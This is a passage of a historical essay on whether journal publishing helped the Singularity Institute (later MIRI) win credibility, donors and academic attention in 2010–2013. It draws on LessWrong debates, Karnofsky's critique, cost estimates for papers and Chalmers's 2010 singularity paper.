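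Karnofsky also complained that many impressive people had a loose connection with the institute, such as speaking at the Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By their account, Tallinn had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their ideas, had found none, and was now a donor. Karnofsky said a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

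Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011 and later published an edited transcript with their emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky first asked whether the institute had produced specific papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn replied, "My knowledge of SIAI's research output is limited." He thought the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He wanted it to build practical tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AGI down if it began to behave unexpectedly.

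When Karnofsky said he saw few technical credentials, Tallinn vouched for the staff himself. He had programmed computers for most of his life, and his dealings with the staff had convinced him that they were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. He also reported that at the Oxford conference that January, Moshe Looks, whom he called Google's lead AGI developer, had told AI developers that they really should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

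The two men then argued by email for six weeks, mostly about whether the first AGI would be a tool. Karnofsky imagined something like Google Maps, which works out the best route and leaves the driving to a person. Tallinn thought that someone could easily connect such a system to a program that acted on its answers. He supported this with a link to a LessWrong post and some categories from a book that Bostrom was still writing. Karnofsky wrote that he would change his mind if somebody persuaded him "at the object level", on the arguments themselves, or if he saw a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know more than he did.

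A journal article could have helped with either, by stating an argument more clearly or by winning over some of those people, but peer review would have been a small part of that help. Tallinn's answers are worse for the credibility case, because he was one of the two most prominent supporters the staff could name and had given money without knowing much about their research output.

### Whether academics rated the research

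In November 2011 a LessWrong reader asked how the institute would deal with its "perceived and actual lack of rigor". The reader wrote that essentially no academics believed it did high-quality research, which would make it harder to carry out the strategic plan's proposal to find researchers through professors. Yudkowsky had recently said that building Friendly AI would mostly require a rigorous understanding of AGI. The reader argued that, if so, specialists in AI and machine learning should be able to recognise good work by the institute, but they weren't doing so. Most of its listed publications were high-level arguments.

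James Miller, who taught game theory and was writing a book about the singularity, replied that he had read most of Yudkowsky's writings and thought extremely highly of them. He also praised Shulman's work, including "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?", which Shulman had written with Bostrom. No journal had published that paper yet, so his opinion of it can't have been based on peer review.

Shulman said that Chalmers and various other philosophers had called the institute's work on decision theory a major advance, and that Bostrom, Omohundro and Miller had found its work very helpful for their own. He also cited Evan Williams, a philosopher at Purdue University, whose dissertation named three inspirations: John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. Another example was Nick Beckstead, then a doctoral student in philosophy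 at Rutgers, who said that discussions with the staff had greatly helped his academic work. Shulman admitted that these people were a minority and that the institute, which had no PhDs on its staff, was poorly integrated with universities.

An employee reported this praise second-hand, and several of the people on the list already had ties to the institute. The institute's strategic plan named Chalmers, Omohundro and Miller as Summit speakers who had gone on to do important work. The list shows that the institute had some standing among academics by 2011, but it had gained most of that standing through conversation and unreviewed documents. Williams, for example, had drawn on the text that Muehlhauser would soon cite as an example of writing that looked crankish.

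One item on the list did support publishing. Shulman wrote that Chalmers was frustrated the institute hadn't done more to communicate its decision theory to academic specialists. Chalmers had met the institute's people and could judge the work for himself, but most decision theorists hadn't met them. A paper in one of their journals would have given them a reason to look at the work.

Muehlhauser gave a more defensive reason for formal writing in the same thread, when another reader urged him to explain the institute's strategy in public. He worried that people without the background would decide he was crazy and hold it against him. He compared himself to Scott Adams, the creator of *Dilbert*, who had found that a reader who enjoyed nine of his blog posts could leave over one they disliked. An argument with definitions and references gives a hostile reader fewer chances to misunderstand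 it, and Muehlhauser was happier to point to "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", his new paper with Salamon. He wrote that, apart from Chalmers's article, it was the first to summarise much of the institute's reasoning "with the clarity of mainstream academic form".

### Karnofsky's critique and the reply

Karnofsky (2012) posted his full assessment on LessWrong in May 2012. He now thought he knew enough to judge the arguments. His three main objections were that an AGI built to pursue a supposedly Friendly goal would still be extremely dangerous, that the institute had neglected the safer option of building AI as a tool, and that its scenario needed too many unlikely things to happen together. He had read a very large share of the institute's writing and found no clear answer to any of these objections.

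He was still unimpressed by the institute's standing. He had seen no public statement from Thiel or the inventor Ray Kurzweil, another supporter, endorsing its specific views, and he suspected that they might support it because of the Summit. The institute seemed to publish little per person. He gave "publish more papers" as an example of a "very vague" goal that outsiders couldn't use to measure its progress. Staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books, which he didn't think would engage the people most likely to build AGI.

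Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words in reply. His only conditions were that the text answer his points and that the executive director or a majority of the board approve it for public release. He didn't ask for peer review. He also said he might change his views if the institute secured "more impressive achievements and/or endorsements".

After reading a draft of the post, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that its complaints were either correct or ones that the institute had not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing". Karnofsky called this admission a significant mark in the institute's favour because it made him think that the staff would work on the problems.

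In his full reply, Muehlhauser conceded that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He thought it more impressive that Russell and Norvig's textbook had several pages on AI risk and Friendly AI but left out the much larger field of machine ethics. But he left academic prestige largely to FHI, which had Oxford's name and many peer-reviewed papers. He wrote that the institute lacked FHI's "publishing productivity and its university credibility".

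Muehlhauser claimed other strengths for the institute: the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on LessWrong; *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, which had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists; and the Summit. Karnofsky answered that he had enjoyed all three but didn't find them sufficient. Muehlhauser did cite the institute's recent papers throughout his reply, mostly to show where it had set out an argument. Neither man treated the papers as an important part of the institute's record, although *Singularity Hypotheses* had not yet appeared and several of the other papers were still new or unfinished.

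Karnofsky continued the conversation in October 2013, after the institute had been renamed MIRI, when he questioned Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky about strategy at a meeting whose transcript was later published (MIRI 2014). He brought two people with whom he often discussed the institute, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist. Karnofsky wanted to know whether the institute's work would help and whether it was attracting the right people. Muehlhauser had moved the institute towards technical research at the start of that year, partly because "the traction with academia we get is much greater" than with strategic research. He was comparing mathematical work on Friendly AI with the forecasting and general arguments about risk that had filled most of the institute's papers since 2010. If he was right, publishing could earn academic credibility,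 but the institute had spent much of its effort on the kind of paper that earned less.

### What the donations show

If the papers made donors more willing to give, income should have risen after they appeared. The figures on record are these:

| Year | Amount or change | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $631,794 | Gross receipts |
| 2010 | $500,000–700,000 | Staff's rough estimate, in February 2011, of the past year's income |
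| 2013 | About 75% more than in 2012 | Donations and grants only |

The first two figures come from Karnofsky's interview. Amy Willey, the institute's chief operating officer, added afterwards that she expected 2010 receipts to be higher than 2009's. The growth figure is from MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). The figures count different things, so they can't be combined into one series. But the institute took in more than $600,000 in 2009, when its only peer-reviewed work was three chapters by Yudkowsky, so it could clearly raise that much without journal articles.

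The growth in 2013 fits the credibility case better, since it came during and just after the busiest period of publication. But MIRI warned that comparing 2013 with earlier years was problematic because it had become a very different organisation. It had changed its name, sold the Summit and turned to mathematical research. Its management had also improved. Comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* mention a new donor database and closer checks on the bank accounts, which mattered to donors who knew about the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009. Timelines credits Muehlhauser's years as executive director with greater professionalism and a better reputation among donors. Any of these changes, and not only the papers, could have brought in money that year.

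MIRI also began asking its donors why they gave. The anonymous supporter in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) had come through LessWrong and read the papers, but described this as "largely sanity-checking after I had been convinced to donate". The papers therefore didn't win this donation, though bad ones might have lost it. This is a single account that MIRI chose to publish, but it agrees with what is known of the larger donors. Thiel had supported the institute for years when it had only a few reviewed chapters, and Tallinn relied on conversations. Staff had also told Karnofsky in 2011 that their fellows programme, which brought people to live and work with them for a few months, had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". If personal contact and web essays had already persuaded these people, the institute had little reason to wait for peer review.

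A defender of the papers could answer that these donors were bound to be people who didn't need a journal's approval, because they had given before the institute had much of it. Anyone who looked for reviewed work in 2010, found three book chapters and left would not appear in the donor database. Muehlhauser also thought that a serious attempt to form a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year, several times what the institute was spending in 2011. That much money would probably have to come from new donors or from foundations, whose staff can cite publications when they have to justify their grants to others.

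This answer gives the institute a good reason to have tried. The evidence that it worked would be donors or foundations that had turned the institute down earlier, gave after 2012 and named the publications as a reason. Karnofsky had turned it down and explained why, but he had asked for technical achievements and clearer arguments. The most direct claim that papers brought in money came from one of the institute's own researchers, in the comments on Karnofsky's post. When a critic asked why anyone should pay for his unusual freedom, he replied that some people liked his earlier papers and thought he was writing about the most important topic in the world, but he gave no names or amounts.

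## The case that journal publishing cost too much

A paper that wins over a donor or a colleague can still be a poor use of time if its author could have spent those months on something better. The institute's own staff and supporters made most of this case, in 2011 and 2012. They doubted that satisfying a journal was worth the extra work, though few objected to writing the ideas down carefully. Their case therefore depends on how much time that work took and what the institute would otherwise have done with it.

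### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky replied to Muehlhauser in March 2011, in the comments under *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*. He predicted that after publishing a paper in a philosophy journal so that academics could discuss it "without losing face", its author would have to write a separate essay for anyone who actually wanted to understand the ideas, including philosophers. He asked readers whether they agreed.

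Most people who replied disagreed with him. One was baffled that he could mean it, since he often cited philosophers such as David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and Derek Parfit. A mathematician found the philosophy of science generally easy to understand, and had more trouble with papers in mathematics than with many in biology. Muehlhauser said he found ordinary academic prose much easier than Yudkowsky's essay on CEV, but that this might be because he spent most of his time reading academic prose.

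Yudkowsky then said he had been provoked by a David Sobel paper, linked in Muehlhauser's post, on what people would want if they were fully informed. He had opened it hoping for help with extrapolated volition, but gave up after a couple of pages and wouldn't go back unless somebody produced a "human-readable version". He wasn't sure he wanted Friendly AI to become a subject in which academics could "garner prestige by writing papers that are hard to read", and he suggested that perhaps people who couldn't write plain English should be told to keep out.

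He now worried that if the outreach worked, academics who took up the subject would need publications for their careers and would write whatever referees rewarded. Muehlhauser replied that the institute couldn't prevent this, because machine ethics was already growing into a field and people would write obscure papers in it whether or not the institute took part. He added that clear papers from the institute might even stand out among the proposals for Kantian machines. This is a good answer to the idea of fencing off the subject, which the institute had no way to do, but it doesn't show that writing for journals was the best use of the staff's time.

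Yudkowsky granted that Bostrom wrote clearly, but he thought the institute could probably ignore anything written for other philosophers. In his view, it needed to reach the general public and competent AGI researchers, and philosophy journals were at best "a complicated indirect method" of doing so. He would also reject any work that didn't take for granted analytic naturalism, roughly the view that moral terms can be analysed into terms for ordinary facts about the world. He thought a theory of ethics without this assumption could never correspond to a computer program.

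Sobel's paper was an unlucky example for him. Two years later, the article on ideal advisor theories applied objections to CEV that most likely came from that paper, and one of them still seemed to hold. Muehlhauser himself had said that Yudkowsky was wise not to read it, but somebody had to read it for the institute to find the problem. Other commenters made the more practical suggestion that volunteers with university library access collect and sort the literature for the institute's researchers. This would have saved Yudkowsky from most of the reading he disliked without cutting the institute off from what philosophers already knew.

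### Muehlhauser changes his mind

By 10 April 2011, Muehlhauser had posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, which was four sentences long apart from its introduction. He recommended collaborating with established academics and wrote that work posted on websites seemed to have received more attention and done more good than the journal versions. He also argued that journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, and that their authors had to get past biased reviewers and an aversion to novelty. When a reader asked whether he would argue this case as fully as he had argued the opposite a few weeks before, he said he probably wouldn't take the time.

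One commenter observed that the articles already took time and money to write, and asked how much more of both it would take to make them fit for a journal. Nobody gave an estimate, though the case against journals depended on one. Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom's preprints had presumably been published later, so their success online was no reason to avoid journals. Muehlhauser answered that the preprints seemed to have reached more people than subscribed to the journals, and that many of Yudkowsky's papers had been influential without appearing in a journal.

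He gave no figures for this, and the only numerical comparison in the discussion weakened his case. A commenter who had checked Google Scholar reported that Yudkowsky's two Oxford chapters now had more citations than his introduction to Bayesian reasoning, a much older web essay. Citations measure use by academics, who were bound to prefer the chapters, and leave out the thousands of other people who may have read the essay. But if the purpose was to reach academics, the reviewed work was doing better.

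Others defended peer review for its effect on the paper. One wrote that an author who receives detailed criticisms and an invitation to revise usually ends up with a better article, and that referees stop authors from making unreasonable claims or reviewing the earlier literature selectively. A sceptic brought up Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, in preprints that he never sent to a journal. The reply was that other people had since published refereed accounts of the proof, and that very few unreviewed papers were comparable to Perelman's. One commenter also wondered whether anyone would have noticed the preprints if Perelman had had no reputation as a mathematician. The institute's researchers were much closer to having no reputation than to having one like Perelman's.

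That December, soon after he became executive director, Muehlhauser gave a fuller version of the case in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, a video for LessWrong readers. He said the lack of journal articles had once been his greatest concern about the institute, but he had changed his mind when he learned why it didn't try harder to publish them. He argued that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts and Bostrom's preprints than read the journals, that reviewers were biased and disliked anything that sounded weird, and that publication took between four months and two years. In many cases, he said, most of an author's work came after acceptance, in dozens of hours of "tweaking" that could have gone into new ideas.

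The last of these claims is surprising, because authors normally do most of their revising before a journal accepts a paper, in response to the referees, and afterwards deal mainly with formatting and proofs. Muehlhauser had written in March that he had never published in a philosophy journal, so he was presumably passing on what colleagues had told him. Authors may really have spent those hours, but before acceptance rather than after it.

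To show what faster research looked like, Muehlhauser read out a passage about the Polymath Project from Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery*. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers picked a hard unsolved problem and invited anyone to work on it with him in the comments on his blog. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments, after which Gowers was confident that they had solved the problem and a harder one that contained it. Muehlhauser said something similar, if slower, had happened when Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory on LessWrong. Readers proposed and improved solutions, and the work continued at a workshop and on a mailing list without any journal.

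The comparison only partly supports his case. Gowers was already one of the best-known mathematicians in the world, and another mathematician could check each step the contributors proposed. The project also required months of tidying up afterwards. LessWrong's decision theorists worked quickly too, but most specialists never heard about their work, which had frustrated Chalmers. By the following year the institute was paying an academic philosopher to write some of it up for a journal.

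Muehlhauser said the institute should publish more, mostly as blog posts and working papers, and turn a working paper into a journal article when this took little time. He was glad when FHI published in journals, because prestige drew attention to neglected subjects. One commenter had suggested the same division of labour in April. This arrangement would have given the institute some of the benefit of journal publishing while FHI did the work, if FHI's papers dealt with the questions the institute cared about most.

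### The objections of June 2012

The sceptic began the LessWrong discussion of June 2012 with a list of objections to academic papers. The first was that a journal may take months or years to print one. Muehlhauser replied that the institute usually put a preprint online as soon as the paper was written, so only the official version was late. This reply also refuted the argument about delays that he had made in December.

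The ideas were often older than the preprint, because most of the institute's papers drew on mailing lists and LessWrong posts. The day before, Muehlhauser had talked about Friendly AI for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and the young researcher Paul Christiano. He thought they had covered more than a 20-page paper could, because they agreed on so much background that nobody had written up. The sceptic took this as proof that papers were a poor way to hold a discussion, which Muehlhauser had never disputed. But if the four could talk that quickly only because of unwritten background, newcomers had no way to catch up, and the institute wanted to recruit many more people.

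The sceptic also wrote that most academic publications are hard to get outside universities and that hardly anyone reads them. Muehlhauser agreed about the journals but pointed to the free copies on the institute's and FHI's websites. The sceptic asked why not simply post the papers there, in a more readable form. Muehlhauser thought that many people found papers more readable than blog posts, and that review often improved the papers. One commenter found PDF files nearly as off-putting as a paywall. Muehlhauser had already asked what it would cost to produce web versions too, and had decided the institute couldn't yet justify the expense.

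The sceptic also thought it was hard to get people to read papers. Muehlhauser answered that it was easier than getting them to read Yudkowsky's Sequences. The sceptic called this comparison unfair, saying that anything is easier to read than the Sequences, and wanted the paper compared with a blog post of the same length. Muehlhauser said he had meant that one paper could summarise what Yudkowsky had taken 30 posts to say. He then conceded that a summary didn't have to be a paper and dropped the point.

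The sceptic also objected that papers rarely persuade anyone, and couldn't remember a single informal philosophical argument that a paper had made convincing. Muehlhauser, who was then surveying influential people who worked on existential risk, reported that many had been strongly influenced by Yudkowsky's two Oxford chapters or by Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". His findings are better evidence than one person's memory. But those readers could have found all three works free online, so his findings support writing papers more than sending them to publishers.

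The sceptic objected that papers carry prestige only with a small part of society, and Muehlhauser replied that the institute cared unusually much about that part. The sceptic added that academia selects for conformity and that its referees are both strict and badly organised. Muehlhauser agreed that this was sometimes a problem. He said *Communications of the ACM* might reject an article he had written with Bostrom because it was too philosophical and had no room to answer the usual objections, in which case they would try elsewhere. The article was probably "Why We Need Friendly AI", which *Think* published in 2014. If so, they waited at least a year and a half for a short piece to appear.

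The sceptic wasn't reassured that some journals were well run, and said there were doubtless pleasant Mafia bosses too, which was no reason to spend time with them. Muehlhauser answered that an author could give up on a bad journal after losing a few hours. The sceptic had just spoken to a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a full year getting one paper published. Muehlhauser said that graduate students have to please their supervisors and particular journals, but the institute's researchers didn't. The institute could therefore limit the time it lost on any one paper.

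The list also included the complaint that neither the institute's community nor its ideas had come from universities. Muehlhauser replied that every new field develops in conversations and on mailing lists before it reaches the journals. The sceptic concluded that papers must be bad for the other fields as well. Two academically trained commenters thought the sceptic misunderstood what papers were for. One said that researchers circulate and discuss drafts before publishing a fixed version that everyone can refer to. The other, who had a doctorate in experimental psychology, said that people read papers to learn what other laboratories are doing and never expected them to work as a forum.

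Near the end, the sceptic thought the institute could get the benefits of a paper without a journal by making a "fairly small" effort to organise its blog posts and add citations. Muehlhauser said the effort might be much larger. Yudkowsky found this kind of work very hard, and the CEV essay had no citations, even though philosophers had discussed some of its subject for centuries. Once an author had done all that work, it made sense to do a little more and publish the result.

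Six months earlier, Muehlhauser had told viewers that the expensive part of a paper was the tweaking that journals demanded. He now thought it was the scholarship, which any careful web document would also need. In the meantime, he had taken two chapters through review for *Singularity Hypotheses* and found the process tolerable. He closed by linking to his two 2011 posts, one for publishing in journals and one against, and said he no longer agreed with either.

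### What became of the 2010 proposals

The institute had already tried to produce papers according to a plan. For the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge, five sponsors offered to match donations up to $100,000 until the end of February 2010. Donors could give to the general fund or choose a particular proposal, many of which were for academic papers. The institute promised to add any proposal that received enough money to a list of active projects that it was "publicly committed to funding".

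Around 1 March, staff announced in MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* that donors had met the $100,000 goal, raising $200,000 with matching funds. According to the final tally in the LessWrong thread *the last days of the singularity challenge*, $78,455 of the $100,000 went to the general fund, leaving $21,545 for particular proposals. One person in the thread gave $500 towards a paper on "hard takeoff", a very rapid intelligence explosion, hoping that more AI researchers would take the possibility seriously. Another considered paying for a paper but decided that the institute could better judge where the money should go.

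A LessWrong reader asked in June 2011 what had become of the papers, and Shulman went through them one by one.

| Proposed paper | Position in June 2011 |
|---|---|
| Containing superintelligence | A conference accepted a paper but its organisers then cancelled the meeting, so the paper was looking for a venue. Shulman believed that Daniel Dewey also had a related chapter accepted for *Singularity Hypotheses*. |
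| Whole brain emulation and AGI | Late. Shulman and Sandberg had submitted a version to the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. |
| Collective action problems and AI risk | Had led to another submission to *Singularity Hypotheses*. |
| Philanthropy and AI risk | An outside author never delivered, and a replacement hadn't finished. |
| The coherence of human goals | Had led to a paper at AGI-10. |
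| Software minds and endogenous growth | Had led to a paper at the 2010 Munich conference, still being developed for a journal. |

Shulman also listed the two papers for the cancelled issue of *Minds and Machines*, which donors had funded before the Challenge. The grants for visiting researchers had been used, and a version of a planned FAQ existed.

Fifteen months after the deadline, none of the six proposals had produced a journal article. None of them produced any of the five peer-reviewed publications that the institute later counted for the years up to 2011, either. The paper on human goals is weak evidence of what the money achieved, because AGI-10 met in the month after the fundraiser closed, and most of the paper must already have been written by then. The proposal on collective action had probably become the abstract that Shulman and Armstrong (2011) submitted that April. The abstract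 followed academic convention, citing eight works in its opening sentence.

Shulman said the institute had been overoptimistic in expecting visiting fellows and other skilled people to finish the papers much faster than they did, and that its arrangements for reporting progress to donors had failed badly. Only two papers had received specific funding through the Challenge, because donors mostly weren't interested in paying for particular projects. He added that the institute had produced other papers it hadn't proposed, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom's chapter on the ethics of AI.

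This record supports part of the case against journals. Two papers in Shulman's report lost their venue when a journal issue fell through, and a third did when a conference fell through. A document posted on the web doesn't face that risk. But the author who never delivered the paper on philanthropy would not have delivered a blog post of the same quality either. Most of the delay seems to have come from a shortage of people who could finish a paper, before any editor or referee was involved. Demand for specific papers was also low. If donors had valued publications as highly as Muehlhauser later supposed, more of them might have bought one when the institute offered it.

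In its summer 2011 fundraising appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, the Singularity Institute said it had published seven research papers since the start of 2010. One example it gave was Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory", which the institute had issued itself. At most two of the seven could be on its later list of peer-reviewed work, since the only papers on that list from 2010 or 2011 are the two from AGI-11. The institute could clearly produce papers at a fair rate when it didn't have to wait for anyone's approval.

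### What a paper cost

For the Challenge, staff had worked out a budget for each proposal. A blog post on the fundraiser, *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), reproduces the one for a paper on anthropics, the study of what can be inferred from the fact that observers like us exist:

- The institute assumed that an ordinary conference paper took 1.25 months of one person's full-time work. It multiplied this by 1.5 because the author would have to bring together many topics, and got about 1.9 months.
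- It priced a month of a researcher's time at $2,400, which came to $4,560.
- Conference fees, flights and a motel added $1,400, for a total of $5,960.

On the same assumptions, an ordinary paper would have cost about $4,400, less than 1% of the roughly $500,000 the institute spent each year. But the monthly rate was low, amounting to $28,800 a year, while Karnofsky's notes from early 2011 put Salamon's salary at about $36,000 and Yudkowsky's at $80,000. If Yudkowsky had written the anthropics paper, it would have cost about $14,000, including travel. The budget was also for a conference paper and included nothing for journal revisions.

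A person who works 160 hours a month for $2,400 earns $15 an hour. At that rate, the 30 hours of pointless revisions that Muehlhauser gave as his limit would have cost $450, and 100 hours would have cost $1,500. If the graduate student in the June discussion had spent 300 hours on revisions, they would have cost $4,500, about as much as the institute expected to spend on researching and writing the anthropics paper. Revisions could therefore double the cost of an article in a bad case, but they would cost much less if the author was willing to give up early.

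The main constraint was probably a shortage of writers rather than money. In December 2011 Muehlhauser estimated that the institute had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written", for which it had done the thinking but had nobody to do the writing. At 1.25 months each, these would have taken one person between three and four years, and about $90,000 to $120,000 in researchers' time. Experience with the Challenge suggests that the real figure would have been much higher. While that backlog existed, satisfying referees took time away from writing up ideas that outsiders couldn't yet read anywhere. This is the most convincing part of the case against journals, though it weakens as soon as the institute can hire more writers.

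In 2012 the institute gave the philosopher Rachael Briggs a $20,000 grant to write an introductory paper on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how an agent should choose when others may be able to predict or copy its reasoning. Briggs would have to condense about 200 pages of material into the 20 or 30 that a journal would accept, which would take many months. At the institute's own rate, $20,000 would have paid a staff researcher for more than eight months.

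LessWrong readers disagreed about whether this was good value. One thought that one paper by Briggs would attract more attention from philosophers than dozens by people they had never heard of. Another warned that the institute wanted papers published in journals on a set list, which no author could guarantee. A reader found that the American Educational Research Association gave researchers up to $20,000 for a one-year project and asked only for an article fit to submit. Someone else wanted the institute to offer the money as a prize, so that it could attract papers from several disciplines and pay for the best.

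One reader also objected to the order of the work. He or she thought the institute should first provide a clear, well-maintained introduction to its whole case, because otherwise academics who noticed the paper would have nothing to turn to next, and their attention would bring in few donations or recruits. Muehlhauser hoped the money would bring criticism as well as publicity. He also suggested a grant for a paper of objections to CEV, and said that anyone who made an argument precise enough to attack had done at least half of the institute's work. On that view, if Briggs had found a fatal flaw in timeless decision theory, the $20,000 would have been very well spent.

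### The publications of 2012 and 2013

Output did rise. In a review of the strategic plan in the summer of 2012, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all past years combined. Since it counted five for those past years, it needed at least six. These are the main candidates, with the dates on which they appeared:

| Publication | Authors from the institute | Date |
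|---|---|---|
| "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" | Shulman, staff (with Bostrom of FHI) | 2012 |
| "Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds" | Sotala, a remote researcher paid by the institute | 2012 |
| Four chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses* | Muehlhauser, Salamon and Helm, staff, for two of them; researchers or associates for the others | April 2013 |
| "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" | Fox, an associate (with Yampolskiy) | 2013 |

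The two articles and four chapters make six, so the claim was about right if a paper counted once a publisher accepted it. But four of the six weren't published until 2013. Only the two articles and two of the chapters were certainly written by employees. This affects the cost because the institute didn't have to pay associates, who weren't employees, a salary for the months they spent writing.

The late chapters are a fair test of the complaint about delay. Muehlhauser was pointing LessWrong readers to his chapter with Salamon in November 2011, about 17 months before Springer published the book, so anyone who knew where to look could already read it. The delay affected readers who would notice the chapter only in a library catalogue or a publisher's list, and the institute had gone to a publisher to reach those readers.

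It's unclear how much time and money the extra publications took. Over the previous year the institute had hired nearly a dozen remote researchers, a few of whom worked full-time on papers and other projects. Muehlhauser rated the institute's work on academic papers and other explanations as exceptionally good, but thought the institute as a whole was a bit behind where he had hoped. He blamed this largely on the effort of launching the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate organisation that teaches people to reason better, and not on the papers. Yudkowsky's rationality books were also on hold. If anything was crowding out research on Friendly AI in 2012, it was more likely CFAR than journal publishing.

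### The turn to mathematics

Late in 2012 the institute announced that it would concentrate on mathematical research, and it did so in 2013, under its new name. It had already handed its rationality training to CFAR and was selling the Summit. It now held workshops where mathematicians and computer scientists worked on open problems in Friendly AI. One such problem, which Muehlhauser had described in the 2011 video, was how an agent can make good decisions when it can rewrite the code it uses to make them.

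Part of the reason was pressure from supporters. Muehlhauser wrote in the summer of 2012 that supporters were anxious for the institute to move from movement-building to Friendly AI research, and that he had been fighting for this since he became executive director. Fundraising had been difficult, and one donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders. But supporters were complaining about all of the institute's outreach, and the Summit and the rationality work were much larger items than the papers.

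Muehlhauser gave further reasons in an October 2013 conversation with Karnofsky, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said that for most of its history MIRI had worked on strategic research, community-building and rationality training, but that CFAR, FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, were now doing this work. He also said that technical research got more traction with academics. He described his reasons as more "spread out across many different things" than Yudkowsky's.

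None of this is a judgement that the papers were a waste. If FHI could write about strategy as well as MIRI could, MIRI had good reason to leave the subject to FHI even if its own papers had been worth the money. The remark about traction is closer to a criticism, but of the papers' subject matter. Muehlhauser still wanted academics' attention and had concluded that theorems were a better way to get it than forecasts. Yudkowsky could be satisfied for a different reason, because he had always wanted to reach competent AGI researchers, who were more likely to read mathematics than moral philosophy.

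MIRI also kept writing about strategy for a while. It put its two long reports of 2013 on its own website first, and the survey of responses to AI risk went to a journal later. This was close to Muehlhauser's recommendation in December 2011 that staff put a working paper online first and take it to a journal only if that didn't take too much of their time.

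## Chalmers's paper and the symposium on it, 2010–2012

A few months before Muehlhauser first urged the institute to publish in journals, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010), a 59-page paper on the intelligence explosion and what people should do about it. David Chalmers was a philosopher outside the institute, at the Australian National University, and was already well known for his work on consciousness. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called the paper the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers wanted to make the argument more rigorous and to bring it to philosophers and scientists, who had mostly ignored it. His paper is therefore an early test of whether a journal article could interest academics in the subject, though his reputation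 gave it an advantage few authors would have had.

### How Chalmers came to the subject

Chalmers began thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. In his 2012 response to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*, he recalled feeling that he had thought of the idea himself, though he had probably picked it up from others. He argued for it on Australian television in 1996. The next year he found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website, along with the suggestion that machines might become faster and more intelligent at the same time.

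Chalmers said that an invitation to speak at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit in New York "spurred" him to think further. He then tried out the material on other audiences, including cadets at West Point and a conference on consciousness in Tucson. He also presented it in Oxford on 10 May, under the title of the eventual paper, according to a notice for the Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010).

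In *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), the blog post that launched that summer's appeal, the Singularity Institute told donors that it had "helped" Chalmers write the paper. His footnotes support this if "helped" means that the institute's staff encouraged him and commented on his work. Besides acknowledging the invitation, he thanked Shulman and Vassar for comments and referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for a "far more extensive treatment" of how to give machines good values. He also thanked Hofstadter, Hutter and the AI researcher Drew McDermott, among others, and nothing suggests that the institute's staff wrote any of the paper.

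A website and a public conference thus did more than any journal article to interest Chalmers in the subject. He twice recommended *Creating Friendly AI*, an unreviewed web document.

### The argument, premise by premise

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

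1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++ within centuries or so. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", and he defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to build such systems would count. He didn't define the term to include everything that might prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly empty.

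Chalmers's predictions were cautious by the standards of the institute's circle. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Yudkowsky had predicted in 1996 that a singularity would occur by 2021, an estimate he later dropped.

Chalmers supported the first premise with two arguments. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers deny that a simulated brain would understand anything. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine that acted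 superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

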